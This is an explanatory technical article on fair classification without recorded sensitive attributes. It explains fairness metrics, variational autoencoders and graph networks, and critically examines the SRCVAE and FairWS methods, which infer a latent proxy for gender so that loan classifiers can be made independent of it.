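# Inferring unrecorded sensitive attributes from graphs and text with variational autoencoders for fair classification

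## What fairness requires when group membership is not recorded

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to keep automated decisions from depending unfairly on a sensitive attribute, written S, such as gender, race or age. Most methods need the value of S for every person in the training data, but many organisations do not have it. One family of methods estimates S from the data an organisation does hold. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that compresses each person's record into a few hidden variables and then rebuilds the record from them. One of these variables serves as a proxy for S, and developers train the classifier so that its predictions do not depend on that proxy.

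Suppose a lender has, for each applicant, a list of features (income, occupation, postcode, model of car), a record of payments to and from other customers, and the messages the applicant has written to its staff. It has never collected gender or age, perhaps because the law restricts it from asking. It wants a classifier that decides who gets a loan and treats women and men, young and old, evenly. Withholding gender from the classifier does not guarantee this.

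A classifier can discriminate by gender even when its data has no gender column. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", which are other features from which a model can predict the sensitive attribute. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021), in *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, give an example from car insurance, where the colour and model of the car, combined with the driver's occupation, can bring gender bias into the price. Suppose a lender trains a classifier on its own past approvals, and its loan officers used to turn down women more often than men in the same financial position. The classifier reproduces that pattern because it predicts those approvals more accurately if it gives lower scores to applicants whose occupations and cars are common among women.

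*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) explains the legal distinction between disparate treatment, where a decision rests partly on the person's sensitive attribute, and disparate impact, where outcomes fall disproportionately on one group. Deleting the column prevents disparate treatment but leaves disparate impact unchanged. The paper's method uses S to train the classifier but not to make decisions. The lender cannot use this method because it has no S to train with.

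### Measuring the difference between groups

Suppose an auditor has found out the gender of twenty applicants, and also knows which of them would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay | 5 | 5 |
| Would repay, and approved | 3 | 4 |
| Would default | 5 | 5 |
| Would default, and approved | 1 | 4 |
| All approved | 4 | 8 |

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. The demographic parity gap is the distance from that ideal:

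$$|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=0)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=1)| = |0.4-0.8| = 0.4.$$

The p-rule is the smaller of the same two rates divided by the larger, which is 50% here. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a threshold of 80%, although Zafar and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law does not specify a formula. The p-rule can be low even when the difference between the rates is small. For example, approval rates of 2% and 4% also have a p-rule of 50%, but differ by only 0.02.

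Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Three of five women and four of five men in that group got a loan, so the equal opportunity gap is $|0.6-0.8|=0.2$. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Those rates are 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men, a gap of 0.6. Most of the extra loans that men get in this table will therefore go bad. Grari and colleagues report equalized odds as separate gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The false negative gap equals the equal opportunity gap because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

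These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If instead four of the ten women and eight of the ten men in the table would repay, and the lender approves exactly those twelve people, the parity gap is still 0.4 and the p-rule still 50%, but both equalized odds gaps are zero. Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor in such cases. They add that it lets a lender choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as the approval rates match.

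Their alternative also has a weakness, because it assumes the label Y is correct. Zafar and colleagues think proportional outcomes suit cases where past decisions were biased against a group, but can mislead where the true label is available. A lender fits neither case fully, because it learns who repays only among the people it chose to lend to.

All these calculations need S. In published experiments, researchers take a dataset that includes the attribute, hide it during training, and then use it to score the result. A real lender cannot do this because it has no record of the attribute.

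### Dependence between a prediction and an attribute

Demographic parity amounts to statistical independence between $\hat{Y}$ and S, and equalized odds to independence among people with the same Y. To train a classifier towards either goal, developers need a single number for dependence that they can push down. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write the general recipe as

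$$\min_f\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fairness}},$$

where the first term measures prediction error, the second measures dependence on S, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Much turns on the choice of the second term, as one invented case shows. Let a lender with equal numbers of women and men give every woman a score of 0.5, half of the men 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

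Covariance takes the least computation. For a score R it equals $E[RS]-E[R]\,E[S]$, and dividing it by the standard deviations of R and S gives the Pearson correlation. Zafar and colleagues penalise the covariance between S and an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, because the p-rule is very hard to optimise directly. In the invented case the average score is 0.5 for both groups, so the covariance is exactly zero. Yet if the lender approves scores above 0.6, half of the men and none of the women get a loan. Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues (2019) object more generally in *Rényi Fair Inference* that Pearson correlation captures only linear dependence and can be zero when the dependence is strong.

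Liu and colleagues point out that some papers compute the parity gap after turning scores into yes-or-no decisions and others do not. This can mislead readers, because this lender has a gap of zero with average scores and 0.5 with decisions.

(When both variables are binary, zero covariance does imply independence. The trouble starts with continuous scores and vectors, and a VAE produces vectors.)

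Mutual information avoids the problem. It compares the joint probability of each pair of values with the probability that independence would imply:

$$I(R;S)=\sum_{r,s}p(r,s)\log\frac{p(r,s)}{p(r)\,p(s)}.$$

Mutual information is zero only when the score and the sensitive attribute are independent. In the invented case, the score reveals gender with certainty, so mutual information reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The drawback is that it has to be estimated. Baharlouei and colleagues observe that earlier methods had to approximate the probabilities with a fitted model, so they could not guarantee fairness even when training went perfectly.

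Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions, such as the scores of women and the scores of men. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the formal definition: the largest difference in average value that any function from a certain restricted class can produce between the two. In practice one chooses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are, and computes

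$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)],$$

which is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity across groups. The kernel matters a good deal. With $k(x,y)=xy$ the formula reduces to the squared difference in means, and it is zero for the invented lender. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-10(x-y)^2}$, it comes to about 1.10. Liu and colleagues complain that MMD can report a large distance when groups differ mainly in scale or variance, and they propose a normalised alternative. That may help with training, but in the invented case the difference in variance is the whole reason women get no loans.

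The last measure is the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) correlation, which *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) traces back to a paper of 1935. It is the highest Pearson correlation obtainable after transforming each variable by any function at all:

$$\text{HGR}(U,V)=\sup_{f,g}\;\text{corr}\big(f(U),g(V)\big).$$

HGR is zero only if U and V are independent, and one if the dependence is strict. For the invented lender, suppose f turns a score of 0.5 into 1 and any other score into −1, while g turns women into 1 and men into −1. The correlation is then 1. Variables with a few discrete values don't require a search for f and g. Baharlouei and colleagues use a theorem by which HGR equals the second-largest singular value of a matrix with entries $p(u,v)/\sqrt{p(u)p(v)}$. This method gives 0.41 for approvals and gender in the auditor's table. For continuous vectors,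 Grari and colleagues train two neural networks to approximate the best f and g. If the networks miss the best pair, the estimate tends to be too low.

### The variational autoencoder

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model assumes influences the data. If gender affects an applicant's occupation, car and spending, a model that searches for hidden causes of those features may find gender or something closely related to it.

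*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which uses neural networks to fit a latent-variable model. Kingma and Welling assume that each record x is generated in two steps. First, a latent vector z is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$, which is usually a standard normal. Then x is drawn from a distribution $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, whose parameters are computed from z by a neural network called the decoder. For yes-or-no features, the decoder gives the probability of "yes" for each one.

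The usual way to fit a model is to choose $\theta$ so that the observed data become as probable as possible. Here that would mean averaging over every z that could have produced x:

$$p_\theta(x)=\int p(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)\,dz.$$

This integral has no formula and takes a lot of computation to approximate because it contains a neural network. For the same reason, one cannot calculate exactly which values of z are likely given x. The VAE handles both difficulties by adding a second network, the encoder, which estimates z from x.

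For a single applicant, training runs as follows. The encoder reads x and puts out a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension. Together they define a normal distribution $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ over the values of z that might lie behind this record. Next comes a random draw from that distribution, which poses a problem, because training works by calculating how a small change in each network weight would change the result, and a plain random draw gives no usable path for that calculation. Kingma and Welling therefore draw a separate noise vector $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal and set

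$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon,$$

with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. All the randomness now sits in $\varepsilon$, and z changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$. They call this reparameterisation. The decoder then turns z into a distribution over x, and an optimiser adjusts both networks to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\underbrace{E_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}.$$

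The reconstruction term is higher when the decoder assigns high probability to the real record. If the applicant owns a car and the decoder assigns that a probability of 0.9, the feature contributes $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. A probability of 0.1 would contribute −2.30.

The other term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For normal distributions it has a closed form, $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$. A latent dimension with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for everybody adds nothing to the divergence and carries no information about anybody, while one with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ adds 0.82. So z encodes a piece of information only where doing so improves reconstruction by more than it increases the divergence.

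The name of the objective comes from an identity that *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives in a few lines:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)+D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ cannot exceed the log-probability of the data. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ makes the data more probable under the model, brings the encoder's approximation closer to the exact posterior, or both.

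Maximising the ELBO makes z encode whatever best helps to reconstruct the records, and for loan applicants that could easily be wealth. Neither term of the ELBO refers to gender, so any reason to interpret z as gender has to come from elsewhere.

### Payment links and messages as data

The lender's payment records form a graph: a set of nodes, here the applicants, and a set of edges, here the payments between them. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, were predicting properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes, but their description covers most such networks. In each round, node v collects a message from every neighbour w and then updates its own vector h:

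$$h_v^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_v,\;\sum_{w\in N(v)}M(h_w,h_v,e_{vw})\Big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of v's neighbours, $e_{vw}$ describes the edge between v and w, M computes each message, and U computes the update. Training determines both M and U. After k rounds, a node's vector reflects every node within k steps of it.

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular type of graph neural network, the message from node $w$ to its neighbour $v$ is $w$'s vector divided by $\sqrt{\deg(v)\deg(w)}$, where deg counts a node's links. If an applicant has payment links to two people, each of whom also has two links, both messages get a weight of one half, so their sum is the average of the two neighbours' vectors. If both neighbours draw a pension, recorded as a 1 in their vectors, the sum also has a 1 in that position, whatever the applicant's own file contains. Other people's data has then given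 the network a hint of the applicant's age.

A person's links can hint at an unrecorded attribute because of homophily, the tendency of linked people to share attributes. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) measured the effect on two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network, treating the user's region as the sensitive attribute and predicting the user's field of work. In the first sample, 95% of links joined people from the same region, compared with about 54% expected from random linking. A neural network that used only each person's own features had a demographic parity gap of 3.8 percentage points and an equal opportunity gap of 2.2. A graph convolutional network (GCN), which also used the links, had gaps of 9.9 and 9.1. The GCN was also more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, so a lender would have good commercial reasons to use the links.

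The pattern was less clear in the third dataset, which covers 403 basketball players and treats nationality (US or overseas) as the sensitive attribute. The GCN's parity gap was 7.9 points compared with 6.0, a difference within the variation between runs, but the equal opportunity gap nearly tripled, from 6.1 to 17.8.

Messages must be converted into numbers before these models can use them. The simplest method counts how often each word and each pair of adjacent words occurs, which gives one long vector per applicant. Each occurrence of "my husband" adds one to the entry for that pair. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) fed Amazon product reviews to a VAE in this form, with a decoder that predicts counts instead of yes-or-no answers.

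### An autoencoder that removes a known attribute

The reviews were a side experiment. Louizos and colleagues mainly wanted a representation of people from which a classifier could predict the label y but not the sensitive attribute s, and they assumed that s was on record for everyone. Their encoder and decoder both receive s as an extra input, and the bound becomes

$$E_{q_\phi(z\mid x,s)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z,s)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x,s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

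Because the decoder already has s, storing it in z as well gains little, and the KL term penalizes it. But when s and y are correlated, an autoencoder trained without the label can produce a z that is useless for predicting y, so Louizos and colleagues added a second layer of latent variables tied to the label. The label then lets information about s leak back in, so they also penalized the MMD between the latent vectors of the two groups.

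"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" tested how much information about the sensitive attribute s remained in the learned representation z by training a linear and a non-linear classifier to predict s from z. On the Adult income data (45,222 people, with age as the sensitive attribute), an earlier clustering method by Zemel and colleagues had the best accuracy and the lowest discrimination score, but the non-linear classifier could still recover age from its output. The paper's own model removed more of this information, and adding a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to it considerably reduced discrimination.

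Results on a set of 147,473 patient records are less informative about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Only 15% of the patients were hospitalized, and every classifier seems to have predicted "no" for every patient, which would automatically make its parity gap zero.

The lender's obstacle is that the encoder, the decoder and the MMD penalty all use s. Grari and colleagues reversed the design by withholding s from the model and trying to make z capture it.

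### What the lender may still know

How well such a reversal can work depends on what information about S is left.

A lender may have the attribute for only some people. Users of social networks often leave such fields blank, and Dai and Wang cite a figure of 14% for teenage Facebook users who made their full profiles public. Developers can train an estimator on the people who did answer and apply it to the rest. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), that this approach becomes unsuitable when the attribute is missing for too many people. However, Dai and Wang designed their method for very sparse records, and in the first Pokec sample they supplied the attribute for 200 of 67,797 people. The share missing may matter less than how easily the estimator can predict the attribute from features and links.

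At the other extreme, a lender may have no records of S and no idea which features relate to it. Some methods for this situation cluster similar people and treat the clusters as demographic groups. Wang and colleagues point out that these clusters may not match S. Other methods infer no attribute and try to improve results for whichever people the classifier serves worst.

In an intermediate case, nobody's attribute is recorded, but an expert can say which features it influences. For the Adult data with gender as the attribute, Grari and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on a person's race, age or native country but does affect education and type of work. Wang and colleagues' survey classifies this method as "completely missing", along with the clustering methods. That label describes the dataset accurately, but the method also requires the expert's list, which is itself information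 about S.

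## Inferring the attribute from an assumed causal graph

Grari and colleagues' method, SRCVAE (Sensitive Retrieval Causal Variational Autoencoder), has two stages. The first fits a VAE whose latent vector z is meant to capture the missing attribute. The second trains a classifier whose predictions do not depend on z, so the classifier's fairness is limited by how well z captures the attribute.

### The expert's split

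In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. SRCVAE assumes a graph with four parts: the sensitive attribute S, the features $x_c$ that S does not influence, the features $x_d$ that it does, and the label y. $x_c$ may influence $x_d$, and S, $x_c$ and $x_d$ may all influence y. An expert assigns each feature to $x_c$ or $x_d$ without needing to know anyone's value of S.

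For the Adult income data, with gender as S and income as y, Grari and colleagues put race, age and native country in $x_c$, since gender does not affect them. They put education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, marital status and position in the household in $x_d$.

Two people in such a dataset might both be white, 40 years old and born in the United States, while one works 50 hours a week in a skilled trade and the other works 25 hours in an office. Their values of $x_c$ are identical, so $x_c$ cannot explain the difference in jobs and hours. In the assumed graph, the only other cause is gender. A latent vector that explains what $x_c$ does not explain in $x_d$ and y should therefore encode gender.

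SRCVAE adapts an earlier design that had a different purpose. In *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) had S on record and gave it to the decoder, so that the latent vector would hold everything about a person except S. They could then change S, generate the record the same person might have had as the other gender, and train a classifier to score both versions alike. In SRCVAE, $x_c$ replaces S as the known input, so gender becomes part of what the latent vector z should hold. SRCVAE needs only a distribution over z for each person, not alternative records.

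### The factorisation and the bound

The graph determines how the decoder's probability breaks up:

$$p_\theta(x_c,x_d,y\mid z)=p(x_c)\;p_\theta(x_d\mid x_c,z)\;p_\theta(y\mid x_c,x_d,z).$$

The first factor does not contain z, because the graph has no arrow between z and $x_c$. It contains no network weights either, so training can ignore it. The second factor predicts education, hours and the remaining features from race, age, country and z. The third predicts income from all of these variables.

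The encoder receives the whole record, including the label, and puts out a normal distribution $q_\phi(z\mid x_c,x_d,y)$. The bound is the ELBO with the known causes added as an input to the decoder:

$$\log p_\theta(x_c,x_d,y)\;\ge\;E_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x_d,y\mid x_c,z)\big]+\log p(x_c)-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x_c,x_d,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The lender needs the encoder only while training the classifier, so the encoder can take y as an input even though the lender does not know whether a new applicant will repay. The finished classifier takes $x_c$ and $x_d$ and does not compute z.

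### Why MMD replaces the KL term

SRCVAE does not maximise this bound as it stands. Grari and colleagues replace the KL term, citing two faults that Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, trace to the ELBO itself. Write x for a whole record and $q_\phi(z)$ for the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of z over all records pooled together. The average KL term then splits in two:

$$E_x\big[D_{KL}(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

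The mutual information term $I(x;z)$ penalizes any information z carries about x. If the decoder is flexible enough to fit the data without z, the ELBO is highest when z carries none. Zhao and colleagues produced this failure with a powerful decoder for images of handwritten digits, and a classifier trained on the latent vectors did no better than random guessing.

The other fault is overfitting. Zhao and colleagues consider a dataset of two numbers, −1 and 1. The encoder can push the two latent means towards plus and minus infinity while shrinking both standard deviations towards zero. Reconstruction then improves faster than the KL term grows, so the ELBO rises without limit even though the encoder's distribution moves infinitely far from the correct one. On the digit images, ELBO training spread the latent vectors much too widely, especially when the training set was small.

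Their remedy, in the form that SRCVAE uses, requires only that the pooled distribution resemble the prior, and measures the resemblance by MMD. Suppose, for example, that half of the records belong to women, and the encoder gives every woman $\mu=-0.8$ and every man $\mu=0.8$, with $\sigma=0.6$ for all. The KL term is 0.51 per person, so encoding gender this way is worthwhile only if it improves reconstruction by at least that much. But the pooled latent values have mean 0 and variance 1, as the prior does. With the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared MMD between the two distributions is about 0.003, compared with about 1.14 if the encoder moved both clusters far away from zero. The encoder can therefore separate women from men with almost no penalty under MMD.

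Unfortunately, z can also store age with almost no penalty. Grari and colleagues expect $x_c$ to drop out of z, like s in the model of Louizos and colleagues, because the KL term penalises z for repeating information the decoder already has. But Grari and colleagues remove that term. A latent dimension that encoded age exactly could still look like a standard normal across the population, and MMD would be close to zero. *InfoVAE* recommends removing the information penalty entirely only when the decoder is complex and the model might ignore z, and keeping it for simple decoders. A decoder for a dozen columns of census data is probably closer to the simple kind.

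### Keeping the known causes out of z

Grari and colleagues reported in 2020 that several earlier systems trained on the ordinary ELBO had this kind of leakage, with information about the known attribute still entering the latent vector despite the KL term. They also observed that passing the attribute to the encoder can encourage this. SRCVAE's encoder receives $x_c$, so it runs the same risk.

If z contains age, the second stage will make loan decisions independent of age, although the lender wanted them to be independent of gender. Encoding age may also leave less capacity in z for gender. SRCVAE therefore needs an explicit penalty on dependence between $x_c$ and z, and several penalties were candidates.

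*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019), the source of SRCVAE's MMD term, used a second set of MMD terms for this purpose. It compared the latent vectors of each demographic group with the prior, using the records of 129,633 Stanford hospital patients. This is manageable with two genders or four age bands, but in Adult, $x_c$ combines exact age with race and native country. Most of the thousands of possible combinations would contain a handful of people or none.

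Another option is to train an adversary, a network that predicts $x_c$ from z, while training the encoder to make those predictions less accurate. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) identifies a weakness in this approach for continuous variables such as age. An adversary that minimises squared error learns to predict the average $x_c$ for each z, so the encoder only has to make those averages equal. Suppose everyone with a low z is 40 years old, while half of those with a high z are 20 and half are 60. The adversary's best prediction is 40 for everyone, so it misses the dependence between age and z.

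HGR correlation does detect it, because it allows a transformation of age as well as one of z. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) worked out how to estimate HGR with two neural networks. In SRCVAE, network f takes $x_c$ and outputs one number per person, and network g does the same with z. Each network's outputs are adjusted to have a mean of zero and a variance of one within the batch, and the estimate is the average product of the two adjusted numbers. The adjustment makes this average a Pearson correlation, so the networks can't inflate it simply by outputting larger numbers. Training f and g to raise the correlation brings it closer to HGR.

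The complete objective for the first stage is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{w_f,w_g}\;-E\big[\log p_\theta(x_d,y\mid x_c,z)\big]+\lambda_{\text{mmd}}\,\text{MMD}\big(q_\phi(z),p(z)\big)+\lambda_{\text{inf}}\,\widehat{\text{HGR}}_{w_f,w_g}(x_c,z),$$

where $w_f$ and $w_g$ are the weights of f and g. (Both published versions place the MMD term inside the brackets after the minus sign, which would reward z for straying from the prior. This must be a misprint, since the objective in Pfohl and colleagues has the sign shown here.)

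Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The encoder draws a z for each record in the batch.
2. Networks f and g take several steps of gradient ascent, to find whatever dependence remains between $x_c$ and z.
3. The encoder and decoder take a single step of gradient descent on the whole objective. The step improves the reconstruction of $x_d$ and y, moves the pooled z towards the prior, and weakens the dependence that f and g have just found.

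The unequal number of steps keeps f and g from falling behind the encoder. If they did, the estimated HGR would be too low, and the encoder would face little penalty for dependence that still existed. Grari and colleagues found that several ascent steps per round made the estimate more accurate and training far more stable.

### What the penalty did on Adult

Grari and colleagues fitted SRCVAE to Adult with and without the HGR penalty. Without it ($\lambda_{\text{inf}}=0$), the estimated HGR between $x_c$ and z was 81.7%, where 100% means strict dependence, so much of z was leaked information about race, age and country. With $\lambda_{\text{inf}}=0.2$, the estimate fell to 22.6%.

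They then plotted both sets of latent vectors with t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close, and coloured each point by the person's true gender. Men and women were largely mixed together without the penalty but visibly separated with it. The causal graph predicts this result, because more of z reflects gender once z is not allowed to encode age or race.

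However, the evidence is a t-SNE plot, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide the distance between clusters. Grari and colleagues do not report how accurately gender can be predicted from z, which would have measured recovery directly. Adult is also an easy case. Its household column, which is part of $x_d$, includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal the gender of a large share of the people in the dataset. A VAE that reconstructs this column well has to store something very close to gender. Grari and colleagues describe the link between features and gender as less obvious in their other dataset, Default, which contains records of credit card customers, but they publish plots only for Adult.

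A lender could do only half of this check. It has $x_c$ and z, so it can estimate the HGR between them and raise $\lambda_{\text{inf}}$ if the result is too high. But it cannot colour the points by the sensitive attribute, because it has no record of that attribute.

The penalty should not necessarily push the HGR to zero either. It enforces statistical independence between z and the features on the expert's list, but a feature that gender does not cause can still be correlated with gender in a real sample. Suppose the women among a lender's applicants are younger on average than the men, perhaps because of whom its advertising reaches. Gender does not cause age, but the two are correlated among these applicants, so a z that was fully independent of age could not be an exact copy of gender.

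### Why z is a vector

Since gender in Adult has two values, it might seem simpler to infer a yes-or-no guess for each person and apply an ordinary fairness method to the guesses. Even the best possible guesses can fail. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a prediction can be independent of the most probable value of S and still depend on S. The proof uses counterexamples, and one is easy to construct. Imagine four types of applicant, 100 of each:

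| Type | Women | Men | Best guess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | woman | approve |
| B | 60 | 40 | woman | reject |
| C | 40 | 60 | man | approve |
| D | 10 | 90 | man | reject |

The lender approves half of the applicants it guesses to be women and half of those it guesses to be men, so the demographic parity gap between the guessed groups is zero. But it approves 130 of the 200 actual women (65%) and only 70 of the 200 actual men (35%). The guesses give type A and type B the same label, although one is 90% women and the other 60%, while a continuous z can give them different values.

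A single continuous number would fix that, but Grari and colleagues use several because they worry that z will pick up causes other than gender. If z is one binary variable and two hidden causes affect the features, the encoder can represent only one of them or a blend, and might lose the information about gender. A vector can represent both. They also prove that if z contains S, a prediction depends on z at least as much as on S, so unrelated information in z does not undermine the classifier's fairness.

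The 2021 preprint reports results for vectors of one, three and five dimensions. On Adult, five dimensions gave the most accurate classifiers at every level of fairness. Three worked best on Default, and a single dimension did worse than several on both datasets. The preprint's explanation is that enforcing independence in a larger space helps the classifier generalise to new people. This may be right, but the experiment measured the finished classifier, not whether the longer vectors contained more information about gender.

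### When the expert's list is wrong

Suppose Adult had no race column. Race would still affect education, occupation and income, but the decoder would no longer receive it as an input. Storing race in z would then improve reconstruction, just as storing gender does. The HGR penalty could not prevent this, because it covers only the features in $x_c$. So z would become a mixture of gender and race, and the second stage would make the classifier independent of both. Some lenders might welcome that, but the same thing happens with unrecorded causes that a lender has good reason to use.

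The 2022 conference version of the paper includes eight tests on Adult, each with a different error in the graph. In four tests, Grari and colleagues deleted a single variable, either race or age from $x_c$, or education or weekly hours from $x_d$. In two others, they swapped race with education or age with hours. In the last two, they moved age into $x_d$ or hours into $x_c$. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was at least comparable to that of the best competing method in all eight tests, and they conclude that SRCVAE is highly robust to errors in the graph.

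That conclusion seems too strong. The tests moved or removed at most two features at a time, and the household column, which identifies husbands and wives, always stayed in $x_d$. Moving that column into $x_c$ would be the hardest test of the method, because the HGR penalty would then push z to discard gender, which is what distinguishes husbands from wives. The tests also measure the behaviour of the finished classifier, so they do not show how much race leaked into z when the race column was removed.

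The two kinds of misplacement have different effects. If the expert wrongly puts age in $x_d$, z absorbs age and the classifier loses some accuracy. If the expert wrongly puts hours in $x_c$, the penalty removes from z any information about gender that hours reveal, and the classifier can keep discriminating through hours. Grari and colleagues therefore advise experts who need to guarantee fairness to put doubtful features in $x_d$. The advice is sound, but applying it to every feature would leave $x_c$ empty, and z would then be an ordinary summary of the whole record.

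Wang and colleagues object that judging how strongly each feature relates to the attribute is difficult without domain expertise. Even expertise may not be enough. Pfohl and colleagues note that their own closely related VAE can fit the observed data and still differ arbitrarily from the process that produced them. A good fit to the lender's records is therefore no evidence that the split was right.

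A missing race column is also a mild version of the problem, because somebody could in principle collect race and add it. Parental wealth, the neighbourhood where a person grew up, and the state of the local job market when they left school can influence occupation, hours and income. These belong in $x_c$ because gender doesn't cause them, but Adult doesn't record any of them. Any of them could explain the difference in jobs between the two 40-year-olds just as well as gender does. In nearly every real dataset $x_c$ is incomplete, so z contains gender along with an unknown amount of other information.

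z can also encode the label y, because the encoder receives y and the decoder has to reconstruct it, so copying y into z is the easiest solution. The MMD term barely discourages this, and the HGR penalty does not apply to y. For a lender, z could then record which past borrowers repaid, and a classifier trained to be independent of z would have to avoid predicting repayment.

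## Separating sensitive from other information with two latent variables

FairWS (Fair Models Without Sensitive Attributes) adds a second latent vector, so that information unrelated to the sensitive attribute has somewhere else to go. Zhu and Wang (2022) proposed it in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, and Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2023) published a longer journal version, *Learning fair models without sensitive attributes*. Their objection to SRCVAE is that features influenced by gender also carry information that has nothing to do with gender, and that SRCVAE cannot separate the two. In FairWS, a vector a is meant to hold the sensitive information and a vector z everything else. (The letter z therefore changes its meaning here, since in SRCVAE it stood for the sensitive vector.)

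### Relevant and irrelevant features

The user of FairWS divides the features into $x^r$, the "relevant" features, which the user believes are related to the sensitive attribute, and $x^z$, the rest. Relevant features only need to correlate with the attribute, not be caused by it. They can be table columns, a graph or text, and Zhu and colleagues tested one dataset of each kind.

For the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the features chosen as relevant were age, marital status and position in the household. Education, occupation and weekly hours went into $x^z$. This reverses much of the expert's split in SRCVAE.

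FairWS assumes that $x^z$ is independent of the attribute, or nearly so, which is doubtful for Adult. In *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021) used the same three relevant features for an earlier method, FairRF, and measured how strongly some of Adult's columns correlate with gender. The correlation was 0.58 for position in the household, 0.14 for type of employer, 0.06 for education and 0.05 for age. Age, a "relevant" feature, is thus less correlated with gender than type of employer, an "irrelevant" one.

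### How the two vectors generate a record

FairWS assumes that each record arises as follows:

$$p(a,z,x^r,x^z,y)=p(a)\,p(z)\,p(x^r\mid a,z)\,p(x^z\mid z)\,p(y\mid a,z).$$

The vectors a and z come from separate standard normal distributions. One decoder generates the relevant features from a and z, another generates the irrelevant features from z alone, and a third generates the label from a and z. The label depends on a because past decisions may have been biased.

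If a woman is recorded as a wife who works 25 hours a week in an office, her hours and occupation have to be in z, because the decoder for $x^z$ does not receive a. But "wife", her age and her income could be in either vector, because the decoder for $x^r$ receives both. The factorisation prevents the model from using a to reconstruct occupation or hours, but it doesn't require a to contain gender or z to exclude it.

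*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes a two-part design for cases where the sensitive attribute is recorded. Like FairWS, it makes the sensitive and non-sensitive parts independent, but it also requires each sensitive dimension to be highly informative about the recorded attribute. FairWS has no recorded attribute, so it relies on the user's choice of $x^r$ to link the sensitive part to the attribute.

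### What the weight β does

The training objective is an ELBO with an adjustable weight on one of its two divergences:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}={}&E_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x^r\mid a,z)+\log p_\theta(x^z\mid z)+\log p_\theta(y\mid a,z)\big]\\&-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x^z,x^r,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(a\mid x^r,y)\,\|\,p(a)\big).\end{aligned}$$

(Both versions of the paper leave out the logarithm in the first line, presumably by mistake.) This is the ordinary ELBO when $\beta=1$, but with a smaller $\beta$ it may exceed the log-probability of the data, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

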